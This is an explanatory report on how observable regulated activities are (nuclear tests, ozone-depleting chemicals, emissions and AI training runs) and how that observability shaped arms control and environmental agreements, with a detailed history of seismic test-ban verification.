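# How observable are warheads, chemical production, emissions and AI training, and which agreements did that allow?

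## What verification requires, and what the four regimes set out to limit

Over the past sixty years, states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and greenhouse gases. Current proposals would place similar limits on training artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each party to such an agreement gives something up and risks another party secretly keeping it. How much a party can find out about the others therefore affects whether it will sign and what terms it will accept.

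The nuclear test ban of 1963 is the usual example. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but kept the right to test underground because underground tests were harder to verify. Other countries' instruments can detect a test in the air. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit doubtful sites more often than the Soviet government would allow. Kennedy (1963), in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, said that the treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

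That explanation is probably right but incomplete. The Soviet Union had rejected the same kind of partial ban a year earlier, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. One year of improvements in instruments can hardly explain why it changed its mind. Comparing several agreements makes it easier to judge how much depends on observability and how much on other factors.

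### Judging and collecting evidence

Verification means judging whether a party is keeping an agreement, using evidence collected through monitoring. Usage varies, and *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts monitoring as part of verification. Separating the two is useful because they can fail for different reasons. Even when a satellite takes a perfect photograph, governments can disagree about whether the object in it breaks the treaty.

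*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report for American legislators, describes a process that starts with the treaty's wording, which determines what would count as a violation. Monitoring systems then gather data, and analysts sort it, discard what is unreliable and compare sources. Some doubt always remains, and political leaders have to decide whether the doubtful activity is a violation, whether it matters, and what to do about it.

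SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty, allowed a modified missile to exceed the throw-weight of the earlier version (roughly, the load it can deliver) by no more than 5 percent. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a hypothetical example in which instruments can establish a 5 percent change with only about 50 percent confidence. An analyst can report the measurement and its uncertainty, but a president has to decide whether that is enough evidence to accuse a nuclear power of a violation.

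The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, so a treaty can tolerate small violations that go undetected. Kennedy reasoned this way in 1963, when he told the Senate that an adversary could not gain enough from undetected secret tests to offset American forces. Even imperfect monitoring discourages cheating to some degree because, as UNIDIR points out, a violator can never be sure of going unnoticed, or for how long.

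### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitor can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm by mistaking something innocent for one. With a given instrument, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

In an invented example, a network of seismographs records 1,000 earthquakes and 10 secret nuclear tests in a year. Analysts score each tremor by how much it resembles an explosion, and raise an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. With a high cut-off, they flag 5 of the tests and 1 percent of the earthquakes, so they miss 5 violations and raise 10 false alarms. They then lower the cut-off, and flag 9 of the tests but also 10 percent of the earthquakes. Now they miss only 1 test but raise 100 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten is real.

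Is the lower cut-off better? That depends on what anyone can do with an alarm. Suppose the treaty allows ten inspections a year, and inspectors choose among the alarms at random. With the high cut-off they visit 10 sites out of 15 and find about three tests on average. With the low one they visit 10 sites out of 109 and on average find fewer than one, so the more sensitive monitoring catches less cheating. (They could visit the highest scores first, which would repair the damage, but then the extra alarms would have added nothing.)

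False alarms also carry a political risk, since a government may act on one as if it were real. A better instrument or a second kind of evidence can reduce them. If a satellite sees what looks like the flash of a nuclear test, SIPRI notes, analysts can check it against weather, seismic and radioactivity records. In the invented case, a second source that ruled out 95 of the 100 false alarms, and none of the real tests, would leave 14 alarms, 9 of them real. Ten inspections would then cover most of the remaining alarms.

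### Three sources of evidence

A state can gather some evidence by itself from outside the other's territory. Diplomats call the tools for this "national technical means". They include photographic satellites, radars, seismometers and antennas that pick up radio signals. The United States and Russia would run most of these systems even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence. A treaty can still make the systems more useful, and many arms treaties forbid a party to interfere with the other side's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Such monitoring is often described as "non-intrusive", which is a little odd, since it includes photographing a country from above and listening to its communications.

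The other party can also declare what it has, makes or emits. Even a false declaration is useful, because it commits the party to a definite claim that others can test. UNIDIR gives the example of an army of 35,000 that has to shrink by 10 percent a year. After one year the declared figure should be 31,500. If inspectors then count 34,000, the government has to explain a specific number, whereas without the declaration there might have been only a vague suspicion.

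On-site inspectors can see things that satellites and declarations don't reveal, such as the inside of a building. But inspection requires the consent of the inspected state, and visitors to a military base or a chemical plant will also see things unrelated to the treaty, a problem the other two sources mostly avoid. Governments therefore bargain hard over where inspectors may go, how much warning they must give and what equipment they may bring.

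The three work together in a mature agreement. New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications between the two governments in the treaty's first eleven months, along with 16 American inspections in Russia and 17 Russian inspections in the United States. Both countries still got most of their information from national technical means, and used the inspections to confirm what they had told each other.

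### What the four regimes limit

Several treaties limit nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those states use their nuclear plants for peaceful purposes. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, also limited their own long-range weapons. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports no negotiations on a successor. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear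 Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their statement. One obstacle has little to do with what anyone can observe. As the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains, China has less reason to accept a cap because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two countries have more than 5,000 each.

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments adopted the protocol in 1987, it took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations has joined. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from statistics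 without tracking where the chemicals are used.

The climate agreements cover carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. Under the United Nations climate convention of 1992, nearly every state agreed to report an inventory, its own calculated estimate of the gases it emits and removes in a year. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding caps, but only for industrialized countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party sets its own target and is legally required to report its progress, but not to meet the target.

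The things that an AI agreement would limit are less familiar and need more explanation. An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need, and a large one for AI holds many thousands of these chips. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called model weights. During a training run, the chips process a huge amount of text or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

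The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, ten thousand chips would need about 29 days for a run of that size.

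No treaty limits AI training. There are only proposals, and a dialogue on AI between the United States and China that has set no such limits. Wasil and colleagues expect that an agreement would have to detect training runs that exceed a FLOP threshold or lack a license, and data centers that exceed a permitted size. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes a plan that goes further, the British AI official Ian Hogarth's proposal for an "island", a single secure international laboratory. States would ban work on superintelligent AI everywhere else and would need a way to find projects that ignored the ban. Wasil also notes that two bombs had shown everyone the nuclear danger before states founded the IAEA, while experts in 2024 still disagreed about whether and when advanced AI would become a comparable threat. This affects verification because states accept inspectors only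 when they are worried enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly argues that governments would probably pay less for verification in AI than in arms control as long as AI security ranked low among their concerns.

Another difficulty, in AI as in some of the older cases, is that parties often cannot measure what worries them. Experts can measure a missile and agree on the result, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nothing comparable yet exists for detecting that an AI system will do harm before it does so. The proposals would therefore limit computation, as the nuclear treaties limited launchers. Both are proxies, which are easier to observe than the thing the parties care about. A party can exploit the gap between the two without breaking any rule, by fitting more warheads on a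 permitted missile or finding a training method that gets a more capable model out of the same number of FLOP. This gap is much wider in some regimes than in others.

| Regime | What the parties cared about | What they limited | What they observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1963) | Fallout and the development of new weapons | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Radioactive debris, flashes and pressure waves |
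| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties (1972–2026) | The damage the other side's warheads could do | Mainly missiles, launchers and bombers; later also deployed warheads | Launchers in satellite images, declared numbers, weapons at inspected bases |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Loss of the ozone layer | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Production and trade statistics; concentrations of the gases in the air |
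| Climate convention, Kyoto and Paris (1992, 1997, 2015) | Global warming | Emissions, through binding caps for some states under Kyoto and self-chosen targets under Paris | Mostly inventories that each state calculates for itself |
| AI training (proposals only) | Misuse of powerful models and loss of control over them | Nothing yet; proposals would cap training runs and data centers | Nothing yet under a treaty; proposals rely on satellite images, power use, chip shipments and inspections |

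## What makes a thing easy or hard to observe

Some regulated activities produce signals that cross borders. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers on another continent record the waves. Copying model weights from one computer to another produces no such signal.

Large, permanent facilities are also easier to observe. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably detect AI data centers down to about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 high-end chips. Satellites may miss smaller data centers. A missile silo stays in place for decades, so a satellite whose view is blocked by clouds one week can photograph it the next.

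Even a large, permanent object in plain view is hard to judge if its forbidden use looks like a permitted one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the example of a net for clearing debris from orbit, which closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

All of these difficulties grow with the number of sites. After the First World War, the Allies restricted German arms production and sent inspectors to check. Vaynman and Volpe note that Germany had 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. One firm disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning, often unannounced, to check that nobody had converted a factory back to arms production.

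### Limiting a proxy

Negotiators limit proxies such as launchers or FLOP because they can observe them, but some proxies track the danger more closely than others. The best are things that a violator cannot do without. Every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who account for those materials learn a good deal about bombs without seeing one. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited a weaker proxy, the tonnage of warships. Foreign intelligence services could estimate tonnage by watching shipyards, but it is only a rough guide to how well a ship fights.

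A proxy can become a less accurate measure of what it stands for as technology improves, even if no party tries to exploit the mismatch.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, matching a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train will take an eighth as much computation. If the parties keep the limit, it will permit models that would have needed eight times the limit when they signed. If they lower it to an eighth, monitors will have to look for much smaller facilities. If the original run took a 40-megawatt data center, the new one will take a 5-megawatt data center for the same length of time, and satellites don't reliably find facilities that small.

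Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold below which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, because small data centers look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Tracking new chips from the factory and watching the facilities that states have declared should be less affected. So drift can damage an agreement both by weakening the link between the proxy and the danger and by making the proxy harder to observe.

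### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited many such technologies, so being "dual use" can't by itself explain why some negotiations fail. Vaynman and Volpe use two measures instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Its score depends on whether the two versions differ physically, whether they are developed and produced differently, whether their users deploy them differently, and how long it would take to convert one into the other. When the two uses are harder to tell apart, states need more monitoring to catch a violation.

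Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, since the two can differ. High integration makes an inspection more damaging. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to look for armed drones might also learn the design of commercial power systems, weak points in other military drones, and how many drones the country could build in a war. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant would learn about the nuclear program but little about the army.

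How easy a technology is to distinguish determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, and how widely it is used determines how much harm the monitoring does. If a technology is easy to distinguish, states can monitor it from outside and avoid most of the harm. If it is hard to distinguish but has few uses, they can let inspectors in without revealing much else. If it is both hard to distinguish and widely used, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than states would accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where the transparency–security trade-off is most severe.

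### The test on 24 technologies

To avoid choosing convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, which they date from about 1760. They compiled their list from existing ones and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, support equipment and means of production, including semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreements, which would have counted as support for the theory even though states had little reason to limit them.

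That left 24 technologies. Five of them changed enough over time to count as two episodes each, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe weighed the attributes without a fixed formula and gave a score of high or low. They then searched the history of negotiations for signs that detection or disclosure problems had shaped the result. The table compares their predictions with the outcomes they list.

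| Combination | Prediction | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology to 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | Nuclear; chemical; biological to 1953; rockets to 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | 3 of 6 |
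| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Modest prospects, with national intelligence or restricted inspections | Sixteen, among them aircraft, warships, artillery and machine guns | 16 of 16, three of them imposed on defeated states |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Worst prospects | Biological from 1953; cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; space technology from 1970 | 1 of 5 |

*Dual Use Deception* rates 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. It rates none as evidence against the theory, which is unusual enough in political science to be a reason for suspicion.

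The most convincing evidence comes from technologies that became easier or harder to observe over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for missiles. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets and missiles were easier to tell apart, because space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites, while missiles sat in underground silos. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

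Better satellites are an obvious rival explanation. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate focused on differences between the rockets themselves. This answers only part of the objection, because a country must be able to photograph a difference in shape to use it.

Space weapons became harder to distinguish from harmless spacecraft over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not provide for verification, because American officials thought their own intelligence could tell an orbiting nuclear weapon from a harmless satellite. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union flew civilian spacecraft that could maneuver up to a satellite and dock with it, an ability that could be used for repair or sabotage. Armed forces and companies also came to depend on satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between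 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem in principle, but would reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

In June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were stalled, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II limits on missiles. Relations between the two governments can't explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, which makes this perhaps the best comparison in the study.

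### Exceptions and doubtful codings

The only agreement in the dead zone is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Its drafters left out verification, and the Soviet Union violated it. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons program and saw little military benefit in cheating. They count the case as moderate support for their theory because the treaty worked badly. The case is also evidence that states will sign an agreement they can't verify if they think a violation would gain the other side little.

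Motor vehicles count as strong support because no treaty limits them. But Vaynman and Volpe mention no attempt to negotiate one, and their reason for leaving out electricity seems to apply just as well to cars, so "neutral" would have been a fairer rating.

The treatment of chemical technology is a bigger problem. It has the same scores as biological technology after 1953, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. But Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals among the technologies with few uses and biology in the dead zone. They did this by judging whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each negotiation. Chemical companies were used to government inspectors and had fewer secrets left to protect, so governments could persuade them to accept inspections, while biotechnology companies resisted. This history is plausible, but it means the classification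 partly depends on the course of the negotiations, which it should have predicted.

The table's last column also suggests that distinguishability matters more than integration to whether an agreement is reached. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced some agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. Integration made no difference to the count in the high group. In the low group, 3 of 6 episodes produced an agreement at one level of integration and 1 of 5 at the other, which is far too few episodes to show whether integration matters. The evidence for integration comes more from the form of the agreements. For example, the naval treaties relied on intelligence gathered from outside, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

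Other researchers can reach different scores from the same facts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) codes nuclear technology as partly separable, because most power stations use low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe code it as hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it enough for a bomb. Both are right, because the score depends partly on how much access the observer has. An inspector with a sample can tell the materials apart, but satellite images of the plant's roof don't show the difference.

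Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters "all else being equal", and in practice most other factors differ between cases. The United States would ordinarily set far looser verification requirements for an agreement with the United Kingdom than for one with North Korea, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), and that would presumably hold even if the weapons were identical. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, finds that judgments of whether a treaty is verifiable depend on assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses. A set of 29 episodes is too small to control for all these factors.

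### CFC plants, power stations and AI data centers

Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about weapons. Applying it to other regulated objects requires replacing "military or civilian" with "forbidden or permitted", an extension they did not make.

Vaynman and Volpe's two measures describe CFC plants fairly well, but they don't explain why the Montreal Protocol relies mainly on production and trade statistics rather than intrusive inspections. Distinguishability seems low, because much of the equipment in a chemical plant can make many different products, and the view from outside may not show which one the plant is making. Inspectors might learn trade secrets but probably little about the armed forces, much as with chemical weapons, for which states did settle on intrusive inspections. One likely reason for the difference is that CFCs escape into the air, where other countries can measure them.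 Both measures concern the technology and its uses, so they leave out this evidence. A government also has less to fear from a neighbor secretly making refrigerants than from one secretly making nerve gas.

Power stations fit Vaynman and Volpe's scheme badly. Their quick coding of the excluded technologies puts electricity in the dead zone, yet states have made several climate agreements. A coal-fired power station is large, hot and permanent, and nobody disguises it as something else. Emitting carbon dioxide is ordinary, and a given tonne doesn't show whether a country is meeting its target. The difficulty is in measuring and adding up a whole economy's emissions, which a measure of disguise doesn't capture.

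AI training fits the theory better, since a state might well hide a forbidden run among permitted work. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Military systems will probably look like civilian ones, and telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. States will refuse that access because so many of their other weapons and products will use the same technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they possess, although any response would then come only after the damage.

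Their argument is about AI systems whose purpose lies hidden in source code, however, and the training proposals would limit something more physical. A large data center is much easier to find than an algorithm. It is still hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing, and in particular whether they are training a new model or running a finished one, which engineers call inference. Access changes this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter on the site, with no connection to the chips' internal workings, can detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference. Over a long training run, the test caught most violations within a day. (It would not show whether a declared training run had a license, or stayed under a limit on FLOP.)

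Integration is the harder problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, so an inspector inside a data center could see the work of many customers who have nothing to do with the agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that nuclear inspectors can verify compliance without seeing much of the valuable research behind a weapon or a reactor. A power meter might allow something similar for AI, because it reveals far less than access to the code would. If such instruments work against a state determined to evade them, large training runs could move out of the dead zone even while AI as a whole stays in it.

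## Nuclear tests: explosions detected from a distance

Nuclear explosions are probably easier to detect from abroad than anything else states have agreed to limit. Yet 33 years passed between the treaty banning some tests and the treaty banning all of them, which is still not in force. The main difficulty has been verifying a ban on underground explosions, and increasingly on small ones.

### How instruments detect a test

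The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in late August 1949 without announcing it. The United States found out through routine air sampling over the Pacific, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). A nuclear explosion splits atoms of uranium or plutonium into radioactive fragments. If the explosion happens in the open air, wind carries the fragments thousands of kilometers, and aircraft or ground stations can catch them on filters. The mixture of fragments can indicate the type of device, but it may not show whose device it was if the explosion took place on a ship at sea.

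Satellites give a faster warning. They carry sensors that detect the flash of light, the electromagnetic pulse and the radiation from an explosion in the air or in space (National Research Council, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012). Other instruments record very low-pitched sound in the air and sound waves in the ocean.

Rock blocks the light from an underground explosion and usually holds back most of the debris, so monitors depend on seismic waves. Modern seismometers are sensitive enough to record almost any signal, but wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic keep the ground moving, and this noise can hide weak signals. Many stations therefore use an array, a group of seismometers spread over several square kilometers. When a computer adds up their recordings, the signal grows faster than the random noise. The gain is at most the square root of the number of instruments,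 so 16 of them can at best detect a signal about a quarter as strong as one alone could. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a Soviet test in 1985 that an array in Norway recorded from 3,800 kilometers away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. The explosion had a yield (the energy it released) of only a quarter of a kiloton, equivalent to 250 tons of TNT.

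Next, analysts group the signals from different stations that seem to come from the same source. The waves reach nearer stations first, so the arrival times show where and when the event happened. The analysts then have to work out what it was.

### Telling a test from an earthquake

Most seismic events are easy to rule out as nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that over 90 percent of those in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in an implausible place.

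For the remainder, analysts compare different kinds of waves. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock about equally in every direction. This mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock and travel fastest. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much more of the slower shear waves that shake the rock sideways. An earthquake also ruptures a wide surface instead of starting from a small cavity, so it tends to send larger, slower waves along the Earth's surface. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares a nuclear explosion in Nevada with an earthquake near the same site, both recorded in California. The two had almost the same local magnitude, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large.

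Smaller events are harder to identify. Fewer stations record them, the weaker waves disappear in the noise, and mine blasts can be mistaken for nuclear tests because they are explosions too. In August 1997 a small earthquake struck under the Kara Sea, near Russia's former Arctic test site. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), the CIA at first mistook an earthquake that year for a Russian test. Stations could identify unmuffled explosions of about 1 kiloton, but because a tester can muffle the seismic signal to some degree, the Office of Technology Assessment claimed high confidence only above 10 kilotons.

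Seismic waves alone can't prove that an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough conventional explosion would produce similar ones. The best confirmation is radioactive xenon, a gas that forms when atoms split. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock and drift to a distant station. The forms that monitors look for decay within days or weeks, so a detection points to a recent source. Reactors and medical isotope factories release xenon too, so analysts must check the winds. Finding no xenon proves little, because the gas may have stayed underground.

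### The 1958 experts and the partial ban of 1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to assess whether anyone could verify a ban on all nuclear tests. This Conference of Experts concluded that about 170 land stations and some ships could detect and identify explosions down to about 5 kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of events the instruments could not explain.

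The experts had little data on how strong a signal an underground explosion makes, only some chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear test in Nevada. More American tests that autumn suggested that they had overestimated the signal. This mattered because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude. If a 5-kiloton test's signal was 0.3 magnitude units weaker than the experts thought, it would have to be distinguished from twice as many earthquakes. The disagreement over the right formula for signal strength helped to end the first talks on a complete ban. It also started a long investment in seismology, which the US Department of Defense was still funding decades later, according to the National Academies.

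More unexplained earthquakes also meant more reasons to send inspectors, whom the Soviet government suspected of being spies. By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered up to three on its territory, while the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them a 14 percent chance of reaching at least one test. Seven visits would raise the chance to 31 percent. The extra visits would help considerably, but even seven would usually miss every test unless seismologists could first narrow down the list. It seems unlikely that four more visits made the difference between a verifiable treaty and an unverifiable one. The two sides also had not settled how large an area inspectors could search.

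They avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out. The 1963 treaty set up no monitoring system of its own, since each nuclear power already had one, and other countries seemed satisfied with that. The ban moved testing underground but hardly slowed it. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in the later talks, describes underground testing as continuing "intensively". The Soviets carried out 340 underground tests between 1961 and 1989 at their Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan alone. Western seismologists identified most of them at the time from distant stations. Recordings from stations in Central Asia, which became available after the Soviet Union broke up, revealed 26 more, most of them under 1 kiloton.

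### The 150-kiloton limit and the quarrel over Soviet yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions that large were easy to detect, but monitors now had to measure their yield well enough to tell 150 kilotons from 200.

They estimate yield from magnitude, a scale on which each whole step means ground motion ten times as large. The National Research Council published these formulas in 1997, with W for the yield in kilotons:

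- Eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log<sub>10</sub> W
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log<sub>10</sub> W

The constants differ mainly because the rock deep below the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock below the Kazakhstan site is old, cold and solid. A distant seismometer therefore records a stronger signal from the same explosion in Kazakhstan.

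A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.13, since the logarithm of 150 is about 2.18. An analyst who put 6.13 into the Nevada formula would get a yield of more than 400 kilotons, nearly three times the limit.

The American government corrected for the geology, but it had to increase the correction several times as evidence came in. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed inadequate corrections for false claims of Soviet cheating. The same year, the Reagan administration still reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but so did about as many American tests when measured the same way. Because the estimates have random error, about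 half the tests that a compliant state conducts at the limit will be measured above it.

Random errors like these give a cheater less cover than one might expect, because the cheater can't choose which way they go and each further test gives monitors more evidence. Suppose that monitors have corrected for geology and that 95 percent of their estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, the accuracy that American officials usually quoted. If a state secretly tests ten times at 200 kilotons, each estimate has about a one in eight chance of coming out above 300 kilotons, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 74 percent. For ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, that chance is about 22 percent.

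Still, the US Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring as a fatal flaw in seismology so that testing could continue. Van der Vink was not a neutral observer, since he had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. Both governments said they would respect the limit, and the test record suggests they did.

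The solution was to measure explosions at the test site. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories helped diplomats plan a joint experiment, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes as a chance to check each side's measuring methods. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the nuclear device. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable and shortens the part that still works, and how fast it shortens gives the yield. The two countries exploded one device in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another at Semipalatinsk on September 14, with scientists from both sides at each test. After the second, the White House urged the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

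The Office of Technology Assessment had been less enthusiastic about CORRTEX, which requires foreigners at the site of every test it measures and can't detect a secret test elsewhere. The office thought that one or two CORRTEX measurements could calibrate the seismic method, which would then be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The eventual verification rules included both methods. The treaty was ratified on December 11, 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the joint experiments. By then the two states had observed the limit for well over a decade, so the doubts about verification had mainly delayed ratification.

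### The comprehensive ban and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The governments negotiating it no longer wanted to depend on monitoring by the nuclear powers, especially the United States. American systems are better than the international monitoring system, but much of what they detect is secret and therefore difficult to use as evidence before other governments.

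The network's design came from the Group of Scientific Experts, which had met in Geneva since 1976 to work out how countries could share and analyze seismic data. In January 1995, before there was a treaty, the group started a trial network of about the planned size. Over its first five years, the network reported around 50 events a day. Almost all were routine, but once or twice a year an event, such as a mine collapse, needed special study.

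The full system will have 170 seismic stations, of which 50 send data continuously and 120 supply it on request. Another 60 stations record low-pitched sound in the air, 11 record sound in the ocean, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, half of them also for xenon. Sixteen laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organization in Vienna, counted 307 of these as certified by February 2026. Its analysts locate events and screen out those that are clearly earthquakes, but under the treaty each government decides whether an event was a nuclear test.

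The system's main trial has been North Korea's six announced tests between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all six, including the first, when much of the network was still unfinished. For the January 2016 test, 27 primary stations supplied data for the first automatic detection. Xenon detection was less dependable. A station in Canada found xenon after the 2006 test, no station found any after the 2009 test, and in 2013 a Japanese station detected it almost eight weeks after the explosion. The missing xenon caused little argument because North Korea had announced its tests, but it would have mattered more if the government had denied them.

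The comprehensive test ban is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and nine have not. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports 188 signatures. The 1963 treaty took effect within months, although it had no international monitoring. Better detection has not been enough to bring the comprehensive ban into force, but it may well have helped so many governments to sign.

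### The dispute over Lop Nur

In February 2026 the American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that another American official later gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as 2.75. The signal came from the region of Lop Nur, China's test site in the northwest. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

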